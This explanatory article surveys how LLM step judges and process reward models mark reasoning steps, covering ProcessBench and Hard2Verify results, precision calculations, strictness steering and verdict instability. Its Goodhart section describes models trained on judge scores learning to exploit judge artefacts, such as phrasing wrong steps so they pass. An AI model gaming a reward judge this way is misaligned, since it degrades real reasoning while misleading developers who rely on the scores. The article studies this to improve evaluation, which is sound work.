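# How LLM Judges of Reasoning Steps Fail Under Optimisation, and When Voting Among Judges Helps

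## What is a step judge, and what does Goodhart's law say about it?

A step judge is a language model that reads another model's written reasoning and either marks each step as correct or incorrect or identifies the first incorrect step. Developers use step judges because language models now solve hard problems by writing out far more intermediate steps than people can check. The marks help developers choose among solutions, label training data and reward models during training. They are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the correctness that developers want. Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics, says that a proxy tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. The harder developers select or train for a step judge's approval, therefore, the less reliably that approval may indicate correct reasoning.

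### Answers and steps

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides a model's work on a problem into the query (the question and any documents that come with it), the reasoning trace (the written steps from the query to the answer) and the answer. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Software often splits a trace at blank lines, but some models leave a blank line after every equation and others put several inferences in one paragraph. For this reason, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 mathematical solutions with expert labels, used a language model to re-divide the solutions into steps of comparable size.

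Checking an answer is cheap when the correct one is known, since a program can simply compare the two. Checking the steps takes more work, and it can reveal mistakes that the answer hides. Take the question of how many positive multiples of 7 lie below 50, and this solution:

1. Dividing 50 by 7 gives about 7.3.
2. The whole-number part of that quotient, 7, is the number of multiples.
3. So there are 7 multiples.

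The answer is right (the multiples are 7, 14 and so on up to 49), but step 1 is false, because 50 divided by 7 is about 7.14. Rounding down removes the error, so an answer checker accepts this trace, but a good step judge marks step 1 as wrong.

Strong models make mistakes of this kind on real problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. Most of these errors did little damage. Eight were in exploratory passages or the model corrected them, seven concerned supplementary claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that left the answer intact, as in the example above. In the remaining two, the argument for the answer failed and the answer was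 right by chance. One of those questions asked, in effect, whether fitting a mute raises or lowers a resonance frequency in a model of the violin. The solution argued that an amplitude goes down, which is a different quantity, but the frequency happens to go down too.

Lucky answers make up a much larger share of correct answers on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues gathered solutions from older open models, and experts checked the steps. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found an error in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set.

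### Kinds of judge and their uses

The simplest step judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to check a solution. Researchers call this a critic model or "LLM-as-a-judge". Depending on the prompt, it may grade the whole solution, find the first error, or judge a single step given the ones before it.

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained specifically to score steps. A discriminative PRM outputs only a number for each step, usually between 0 and 1, and is trained towards 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. A generative PRM writes out its check before giving a verdict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that generative reward models typically beat discriminative ones built on the same base model in some reasoning settings, but that their scoring is slower and more expensive. Unlike either kind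 of PRM, an outcome reward model gives one score to the complete solution.

PRMs became popular after *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), for which people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions. The OpenAI team trained one reward model on these step labels and another on final answers alone, then used each to choose among many solutions to the same problem. The step-trained model chose better, picking correct solutions to 78.2% of a test set of competition problems. That score is now of historical interest, but the labels, released as PRM800K, are still widely used.

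Human labels are expensive, so later work has looked for substitutes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes rewarding a judge only for correctly predicting whether a solution's outcome is right, and relies on better step checking to emerge as a by-product. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further and replaces the learned judge with a program that tests each step against an explicit rule. It argues that because a PRM is a learned model, it brings back, at the level of steps, the vulnerability to gaming that exact answer checks had removed.

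The uses of a step judge differ in how much optimisation pressure they apply, meaning how hard they push outputs towards a high score:

- **Ranking.** In best-of-K selection, a model writes K candidate solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used K = 256. The model that writes the solutions does not change, so selection can only pick from what it already produces.
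- **Labelling data.** Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a prompted model check the steps of about 64,000 solutions and trained smaller PRMs on the verdicts. Any systematic mistake by the first judge can pass into the second.
- **Rewarding training.** The same team then used its PRMs' verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes well-rewarded outputs more frequent. This changes the writer itself, which may begin to produce steps unlike any that the judge faced in testing.

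### What counts as a correct step

A judge should measure true step quality, which has several possible meanings. Lee and Hockenmaier sort them into four criteria. *Groundedness* means that the step agrees with the query. In an example from *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for PRMs, the problem places John in New York, so a step that has him living in London is ungrounded. *Validity* means that the step contains no error of inference or calculation. *Coherence* means that earlier steps supply what the step needs, so "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing has explained the 42. *Utility* is how much the step contributes to reaching the correct answer.

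A step can be valid but useless, as the line "50 is an even number" would be in the solution about multiples of 7. Lightman and colleagues let their labellers mark a step "neutral" partly to cover steps that are technically valid but poor suggestions. A false step can also lead to the right answer, as the quotient of 7.3 did. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a trace depend on each other, found that most errors in the long traces of reasoning models never serve as a premise for the final answer. A judge that checks only validity is therefore likely to predict poorly whether that answer is right, even if its verdict on every step is accurate.

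The expert-labelled benchmarks mostly test validity. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to look for miscalculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications. Benchmarks differ in how they treat steps after the first error, so a judge giving identical verdicts could earn different scores under each rule. In the example, step 2 is a sound operation on a bad number. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps ambiguous and ask only for the earliest error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on recent olympiad problems, labels every step and counts as wrong any step that derives from a mistake. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, does not penalise a later step that only restates where the reasoning stands, but does penalise one that uses the error to get further. *The Weakest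 Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes, meaning the trace up to a given point, instead of steps. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too.

Experts also disagree under a fixed rule. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists label most of their traces and, separately, had two language models debate all of them. The two procedures agreed on whether a trace contained an error in 79.3% of shared cases. When both named a first false step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time. Researchers usually use expert labels to approximate true step quality, but the approximation is rough on hard material.

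### Labels from sampled continuations

Many PRMs learn from labels that do not measure validity. Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which lets a computer produce the labels. Their procedure has a model complete the solution N times from the trace up to that step (they used eight) and compares each final answer with the known one. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise. With six correct completions out of eight, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1.

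The soft label estimates this probability:

q_t = Pr(final answer correct | x, s_1, …, s_t)

Here x is the problem and s_1 to s_t are the steps so far. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explicitly defines step quality as q_t. q_t is a forecast about the rest of the solution, and it depends on the model that finishes it. The false quotient of 7.3 would earn a high label, because nearly every continuation rounds it down to 7. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways such labels can be wrong. A wrong step gets credit when the finishing model corrects the mistake, and a correct step is penalised when that model makes a mistake later. If the problem is too hard for the finishing model, even a correct first step can receive a 0.

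Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once by sampling continuations and once with a prompted judge, then trained a PRM on each set of labels. The PRM trained on continuation labels was worse at locating errors than the one trained on the judge's labels, and a third, trained on a smaller set of human labels, was better than both. When the team used the three PRMs to choose among eight solutions and scored only the final answers, the ranking reversed, though only one percentage point separated the best from the worst. We would expect such a reversal if the labels measure different things.

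The difference also affects how to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which makes sense if each is the probability that a step is correct. Multiplying forecasts of success counts the same prospects repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked better than the product for PRMs trained on continuations.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition introduces noise, but defend it by arguing that reasoning exists to reach a well-founded result. The forecast may be the better target for a user who wants only the right answer, but it cannot show whether an argument holds.

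### Measuring a judge's errors

Suppose, then, that validity is the target and that a judge accepts or rejects every step. The benchmark of Pandit and colleagues contains 1,080 correct and 780 wrong steps. An invented judge might treat a set of that make-up as follows:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 972 | 108 | 1,080 |
| Truly wrong | 312 | 468 | 780 |
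| Total | 1,284 | 576 | 1,860 |

The judge accepts 972 of the 1,080 correct steps, a true positive rate (TPR) of 90%. It rejects 468 of the 780 wrong steps, a true negative rate (TNR) of 60%. Of the 1,284 steps it accepts, 972 are correct, a precision of about 76%.

Neither TPR nor TNR means much without the other, because a judge that rejects everything has a perfect TNR. One model in the tests by Yeadon and colleagues came close, catching 97.2% of the faulty traces while clearing only 7.8% of the clean ones. (They treat an error as the positive case, so their "sensitivity" corresponds to TNR and their "specificity" to TPR.)

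Precision depends on the material as well as on the judge. If π is the share of steps that are truly correct, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − TNR)).

A judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 60% has a precision of 95% when nine in ten steps are correct, but only 36% when two in ten are. A judge that looks dependable on easy problems can therefore be a bad filter on hard ones, even if both of its error rates stay the same.

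### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The 312 wrong steps that the judge accepts in the table are ordinary measurement error, which would be there even if nobody acted on the verdicts. Goodhart's law describes what happens when people do act on them. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a regularity in observed statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

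*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who has a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and who keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between M and G. For a step judge, G is true step quality, M is the judge's score, and the regulator is whoever selects or trains on that score. A Goodhart failure is then a gap between score and true quality that the selection or training creates or widens. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

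*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. Suppose a step's score is M = G + ε, where the true quality G and the error ε are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge is unbiased, because the average gap between score and quality across all steps is zero. But among steps with a score of m, the expected true quality is m/2, because steps can score highly by being good or by being overrated. When a developer keeps the best-scoring of a hundred solutions, part of that solution's lead is luck. Choosing by score still improves quality in this model, but by less than it raises the score.

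That mild result depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same equation and shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. A step judge with a few severe blind spots could behave like this, and the steps it scored highest would then tend to be worse than those it scored slightly lower.

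In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a PRM trained on school algebra may score steps full of explicit calculation highly, because such steps are nearly always right there. If it is then used to choose among thousands of attempts at an olympiad problem, the winner may be a trace that calculates at length but skips the one lemma that needed proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation grows stronger.

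*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful solvers often substitute their result back into the equation, so a checking line often accompanies correct work, and a judge may learn to reward it. If a developer then instructs a model to end every solution with such a line, scores can rise without the algebra improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which informative answers may be both longer and better, but selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify that example differently, because they reserve the causal label for interventions and treat pure selection as regressional or extremal.

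*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the regulator's own incentive creates the problem, as in the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A model rewarded according to the judge's verdict is in a similar position to the breeders, whether or not it intends to deceive. If a wrong step passes whenever it opens with "by a standard result", training will make that opening more common. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on PRM scores can exploit such artefacts, and Rahman and colleagues report reward exploitation in their experiments.

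The table shows how this would change the numbers. Suppose training leaves 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong, as before, but the model now phrases its wrong steps so well that the judge's TNR falls from 60% to 30%. The judge then accepts 546 wrong steps instead of 312. Its overall acceptance rate rises from 69% to 82%, which looks like progress to anyone who watches only the score, but its precision drops from 76% to 64% and the model's reasoning is no better.

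## How accurately do LLM judges mark individual steps?

On hard mathematics, language models accept nearly all correct steps, but most also accept a large share of the wrong ones. On Hard2Verify, a benchmark of olympiad-level proofs, the best judges reject about four in five wrong steps and the weakest about one in ten. Hard2Verify is newer and harder than ProcessBench.

### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took the problems for ProcessBench from four public sets, covering grade-school exercises (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH) and olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Three experts looked for the first error in each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three gave the same answer. The team dropped solutions on which no three experts agreed, which removed about 30% of them,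 probably including many of the hardest to judge.

A judge must name the first wrong step or say there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so a judge cannot score well by accepting or rejecting every solution.

In the first ProcessBench results, from December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 over the four sets, GPT-4o 61.9 and the Math-Shepherd PRM 31.5. Scores generally fell as the problems got harder, and PRM scores fell furthest. Skywork-PRM-7B went from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, reached 78.3 overall. Researchers still use ProcessBench to compare PRMs, and in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) a PRM from the same Qwen family had the best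 overall score.

### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues published Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test judges on the work of much stronger models. They collected 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time, wrote step-by-step solutions. The team removed badly formatted solutions, leaving 200 with 1,860 steps in total. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, so a judge can't rely on knowing the final answer.

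Fifty-two annotators labelled the steps, and 35 of them had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of grading, which took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review. If a step invoked a theorem, the annotators had to check that the theorem's conditions held and that the solution stated its consequence correctly. By this strict standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were flawless.

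The team tested 29 judges, both prompted models and PRMs, on three tasks:

- **Every step.** The judge marks each step as correct or incorrect.
- **Whole solution.** The solution passes only if the judge has accepted every step in it.
- **First error.** The judge names the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench.

For each task the paper gives *balanced accuracy*, the arithmetic mean of TPR and TNR, and *balanced F1*, their harmonic mean. Balanced F1 on the first-error task is the same measure as the ProcessBench score, so the two benchmarks' scores on that task can be compared directly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 and 2.5.

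Hard2Verify and ProcessBench differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference lowered the judges' accuracy. Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger solution writers and stricter labels. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds two more differences. Hard2Verify's solutions average about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), against about 760 in the olympiad part of ProcessBench, and errors are easier to miss in longer solutions. The ProcessBench problems had also been public for years, so judges may have seen them and their solutions in training.

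### Weak judges accept almost everything

The results for marking every step show which mistakes lower weaker judges' scores. The last column of this table gives the precision calculated from the formula for Hard2Verify's mix of steps, 58% of which are correct.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 77% |
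| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 60% |

TPR hardly changes down the table, while TNR drops from 79% to 10%. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern across the prompted models. As judges get weaker, TNR moves towards 0 and TPR towards 1, because the weakest judges mark nearly every step as correct. Some small PRMs fail differently. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 52% of the correct steps and 75% of the wrong ones, so a step it accepted was less likely to be correct than a step picked at random.

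The team also read the written checks of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance with a TPR of 97% and a TNR of 37%, and found that it repeatedly accepted under-justified claims. In a solution to a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but proved it only for a single input. The annotators objected that polynomials can be equal at one point without having the same coefficients. (For instance, x² and x are equal at x = 1.) Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step and did not mention the gap.

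To reject such a step, a judge has to detect that an argument is missing, because the step contains no false calculation. That probably requires some idea of what a full proof needs. This fits another observation in the paper, that the judges rank roughly in order of their own ability to solve very hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that models may need a certain level of solving ability before they can check steps.

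### What an acceptance is worth

Papers often report only the balanced scores, but readers can calculate TPR and TNR from them. Claude Sonnet 4 has a balanced accuracy of 0.7061 and a balanced F1 of 0.6037. TPR and TNR therefore add up to 2 × 0.7061 = 1.412, and their product is 0.7061 × 0.6037 = 0.426, so the two rates are 0.975 and 0.437. The scores alone do not show which is which, but the paper's appendix confirms that TPR is the higher one.

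On the benchmark's 1,080 correct and 780 wrong steps, these rates mean that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 1,053 correct steps and 439 wrong ones. Its precision is

1,053 / (1,053 + 439) ≈ 0.71.

Overall, 58% of the steps were correct, compared with 71% of the steps the judge approved. Its rejections were much more informative. It rejected 341 wrong steps and only 27 correct ones, so 93% of the steps it rejected were wrong. A developer can therefore trust most of the errors that a judge like this flags, but will miss many errors if they use it to certify steps as correct.

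Certifying whole solutions is harder still, because one missed error is enough to make the verdict wrong. The whole-solution rates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 passed 41 of the 42 flawless solutions and 65 of the 158 flawed ones. Only 39% of the solutions it passed were entirely correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.

### Which errors judges miss

Errors by stronger models tend to be harder to catch. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own and one another's solutions. All three judges caught mistakes most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had their lowest TNR on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini was worse at finding its own errors than those of the other two models. The pattern doesn't follow strength exactly, however, because GPT-5 wrote more solutions without errors than Gemini did.

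This makes it harder to predict how well a judge will do as the models it checks improve. Better models make fewer mistakes, which raises precision, but their remaining mistakes may be subtler, which would lower TNR and therefore precision. Comparatively weak models wrote the solutions in ProcessBench, so a TNR measured there is probably too high for solutions by current models.

A judge might also approve steps because they lead to a right final answer. Neither benchmark isolates this effect. A direct test would show a judge the same steps twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The make-up of ProcessBench does show how many faulty solutions a judge would miss if it looked only at the final answer. It would miss those that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer, which are 7 of the 207 faulty solutions on GSM8K's easy problems and 259 of the 759, about a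 third, on Omni-MATH's harder ones.

Training PRMs on sampled continuations causes some anchoring, because the labels record whether a step leads to the right answer. Zheng and colleagues give this as one reason such PRMs score poorly. Their own PRM, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, averaged 56.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd. The two also started from different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

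Judges seem to miss some errors because they reason too briefly. When gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer before giving its verdict, its balanced F1 on Hard2Verify rose from 61.5 to 74.6, whereas voting among short runs of a smaller model in the same family brought almost no gain. The form of the question also matters, though less predictably. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first step marked wrong as the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

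### Strictness

A judge can also err by rejecting too many steps. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call a judge's overall tendency to accept or reject its "strictness", and show that developers can adjust it without retraining the judge.

The team began by reading faulty checks by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Many of them seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached. In one solution, a step simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The correct result is x + 59, but the judge repeated the step's reasoning without redoing the sum and accepted the step. In other cases, the judge treated a minor wording issue as an error and rejected a correct step.

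Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model's leaning was already present in its hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer of the network passes on, just before it started to write about a step. They tested this as follows:

1. They ran the judge 16 times on each of 500 faulty solutions and kept those that it sometimes accepted and sometimes faulted at the right step.
2. In each run they recorded the hidden state at the paragraph break just before the judge discussed the wrong step.
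3. They averaged these states separately for acceptances and for rejections, and subtracted the first average from the second.
4. While the judge checked new solutions, they added a multiple of this difference to its hidden state at every paragraph break.

The judge became stricter. A second vector, built the same way from correct solutions, made it more lenient. At the most effective settings on the MATH part of ProcessBench, the judge accepted 33.3% fewer faulty solutions with the strict vector and rejected 56.5% fewer correct ones with the lenient vector. The steered judge also wrote better checks. In the example above, it redid the sum and found x + 59.

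Each vector improved one kind of accuracy at the expense of the other. A sterner prompt can have the same drawback. On the first-error task of Hard2Verify, a prompt that told Qwen3-8B to be more critical raised the share of faulty solutions in which it named the right step from 12.8% to 18.0%. The share of flawless solutions that it accepted fell from 94.0% to 78.6%. (These rates count solutions, so they are not comparable with the step-level rates in the table.)

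To reduce the trade-off, the team trained a small classifier on the judge's hidden state, taken before the judge wrote anything, to predict whether a solution was correct. They used the prediction to choose whether to steer the judge towards strictness or leniency. This raised the accuracy of FARE-20B, a version of gpt-oss-20B fine-tuned for judging, from 28.5% to 37.3% on faulty solutions and from 76.2% to 81.0% on flawless ones. The judge became better at telling faulty solutions from flawless ones, but it still failed to locate the first error in more than 60% of the faulty solutions.

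How strict a judge should be depends on what its verdicts are for. Making a judge stricter raises its precision, the share of accepted steps that are correct, whenever wrong steps make up a larger share of the newly rejected steps than of the steps it accepted before. On Hard2Verify, 29% of the steps that Claude Sonnet 4 accepts are wrong, so greater strictness would raise precision slightly even if it removed two correct steps for every wrong one. Losing correct steps may be acceptable when filtering a large pool of training data, but perhaps not when someone wants feedback on a single proof.

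### Judges from 2026

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are models from 2025. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang et al., August 2026) tested newer models on Hard2Verify, with each model judging alone. TPR in this table is calculated from the reported balanced accuracy and TNR, and precision again assumes that 58% of the steps are correct.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.0% | 82.8% | 83.9 | 87% |
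| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.9% | 62.5% | 73.7 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 56.5% | 69.5 | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.9% | 34.7% | 51.3 | 67% |

Only GPT-5.4 is about equally good at accepting correct steps and rejecting wrong ones. The other judges still lean towards accepting steps, and Gemma 4, a smaller open model from Google, does so strongly.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of 2025, because the two teams used different prompts. Gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 74.6 in the first test to 65.4 in the second, mostly because its TNR fell from 61.7% to 50.3%. The newer prompt limits the judge to reporting faults that it can tie to a specific claim, which may well make it more lenient. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the original prompt, practically the same as GPT-5's 85.8, and this is the fairest comparison across the two years. All three proprietary models in the table date from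 February or March 2026, and their successors may do better.

Even a strong model that accepts too many errors in polished olympiad proofs can reject too much sound work in rougher reasoning. Wang and colleagues also tested judges on DeltaBench, a collection of long, exploratory reasoning traces from earlier models on mathematics, science, code and general reasoning, in which people have marked the faulty sections. GPT-5.4 rejected 62.5% of the faulty sections but accepted only about 61% of the sound ones. Only about one section in nine is faulty, so just 17% of its error flags were right. The marking conventions may explain some of this, because the judge was instructed to flag every step that builds on an earlier error, and DeltaBench counts useless sections as faulty along with wrong ones.

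Finding errors in research-level proofs is harder still. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 16 AI-written proofs of research-level statements in which expert referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5, with web search and a high reasoning setting, found 54% of these errors in a single pass, and 76% of the errors it flagged were ones the referees had found. When the model first rewrote each proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then checked the blocks one at a time, it found 66% of the errors, with about the same share of correct flags. Because the set is small, this improvement amounts to about three errors.

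### Is checking easier than solving?

Despite these results, Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, and that a judge may not need to be as capable as the strongest solution writers. They had each of their three solution writers judge its own work. For every problem, they compared the share of steps the model got right with the share of its verdicts that agreed with the experts. The second share was higher on all but a few problems.

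The comparison sets a low bar, though. A judge that accepts every step without checking agrees with the experts only on the correct ones, so its agreement equals the writer's success rate. A judge exceeds that rate if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. On Hard2Verify as a whole, 58% of the steps are correct, and even Llama-3.3-70B agrees with the experts on 61%, although it misses nine wrong steps in ten. GPT-5's agreement of 88% is better evidence that a model can check steps more reliably than the writers of these solutions wrote them.

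Other evidence suggests the opposite. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, a Google system that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, was only 50% accurate when it graded IMO proofs. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 also had a lower TNR on the two stronger models' solutions than on its own. A cheap judge may therefore be adequate for a weak model's work, but its accuracy there is a poor guide to its accuracy on a strong model's work.

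## Does the same judge give the same verdict twice?

A judge given the same item and instructions several times repeats most of its verdicts but changes some, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, saw the same judge accept a wrong step in some runs and flag it in others. The TPR and TNR figures for step judges do not show this variation because they are averages over many steps.

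Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, distinguishes four sources of instability:

- **Randomness between identical runs.** The judge, the item and the instructions stay the same, but the verdict changes.
- **Order effects.** A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. A step judge that reads a single trace has no such choice to make.
- **Prompt wording.** Two instructions that mean the same thing may produce different verdicts.
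- **Choice of judge.** Two models may disagree about the same item even if each is consistent with itself.

Most of the evidence comes from judges that compare two whole answers to a question. It shows how unstable a language model's verdicts can be, but the rates of inconsistency may not be the same for judges that check individual reasoning steps.

### Correctness probability and flip rate

Suppose a judge marks a step as correct or incorrect, and let p be the probability that a single run gives the right verdict on that step. Two independent runs disagree if one is right and the other wrong. This can happen in two ways, so the probability of a disagreement, the flip rate, is

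p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

| Correctness probability p | Flip rate | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 4% | 98% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 2% |

A judge that is right about a step with probability p = 0.9 gives different verdicts in 18% of pairs of runs. With p = 0.02, its verdicts differ in only 4% of pairs, but it is almost always wrong. The flip rate is the same for p and 1 − p, so we can't distinguish a reliable verdict from a consistently wrong one by repeating runs unless we also have a correct label from another source.

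TPR is the average of p over the correct steps, and TNR is its average over the wrong ones. A judge with a TNR of 60% might catch each wrong step with probability 0.6, which gives a flip rate of 48%, or it might always catch the same 60% of wrong steps and never catch the rest, which gives a flip rate of zero. Running the judge again might catch a missed error in the first case but not in the second, so the value of voting depends on how p varies between steps.

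### Repeated runs

Developers usually try to remove randomness by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. Hosted models still give varying outputs, probably in part because rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is processing. A tiny numerical difference can change one token and therefore everything after it.

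*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much variation remains. In a pilot at temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same two answers ten times for each of 50 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the prompts, and 6.4% of all pairs of runs on the same prompt disagreed. In the full study of 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons, 4.9% of such pairs disagreed. The verdict never changed on 87.5% of the comparisons, but it was very uncertain on the rest, where about 40% of the pairs disagreed.

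The flip rate also depends heavily on the judge. On Arena-Hard, it was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's rate rose to 9.7% on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. The study did not measure accuracy, so Haiku's lower flip rate does not show that it is the better judge.

Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found much more variation. GPT-4.1 judged pairs of fixed answers, one by GPT-4.1 mini and one by o3-mini, to 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. It judged each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts. Yorke ran this standard set-up three times on the same day, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed. On average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss) between two runs.

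The averaging accounts for little of this, because counting half-point scores as ties lowers the figure only to 19.3%. A more likely reason for the gap between the two studies is that Yorke's two answering models were closely matched. When a separate run had scored a pair of answers as an exact tie, 43.4% of the outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% for pairs scored at the two largest margins.

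Reasoning before the verdict also seems to add variation. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed between runs, compared with 18% to 21% when it reasoned first. The prompts without reasoning also dropped some other instructions, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The most repeatable set-up is not necessarily the best one. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% when it reasoned first. On Hard2Verify, longer reasoning made gpt-oss-120B a more accurate step judge.

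Yagubyan ran 50 trials at a temperature of 1.0 on each of 29 questions, using pairs of answers close in quality. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the majority verdict. If 40 of 50 runs favour one answer, Yagubyan's flip rate is 20%, whereas Ayyagari's measure, 2p(1 − p), gives 32%. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between runs, so the 13.6% includes order effects. Setting the temperature to zero lowered the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

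Marking an answer against a checklist is closer to step checking, because each verdict is a yes or no about one piece of text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model called Luna gave the same verdict again in 71 of 82 cases. Another system, Jev, outputs the probability that an answer meets a criterion. About 3% of its verdicts on a set of chemistry answers changed at least once in five runs, and all of these were on items with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

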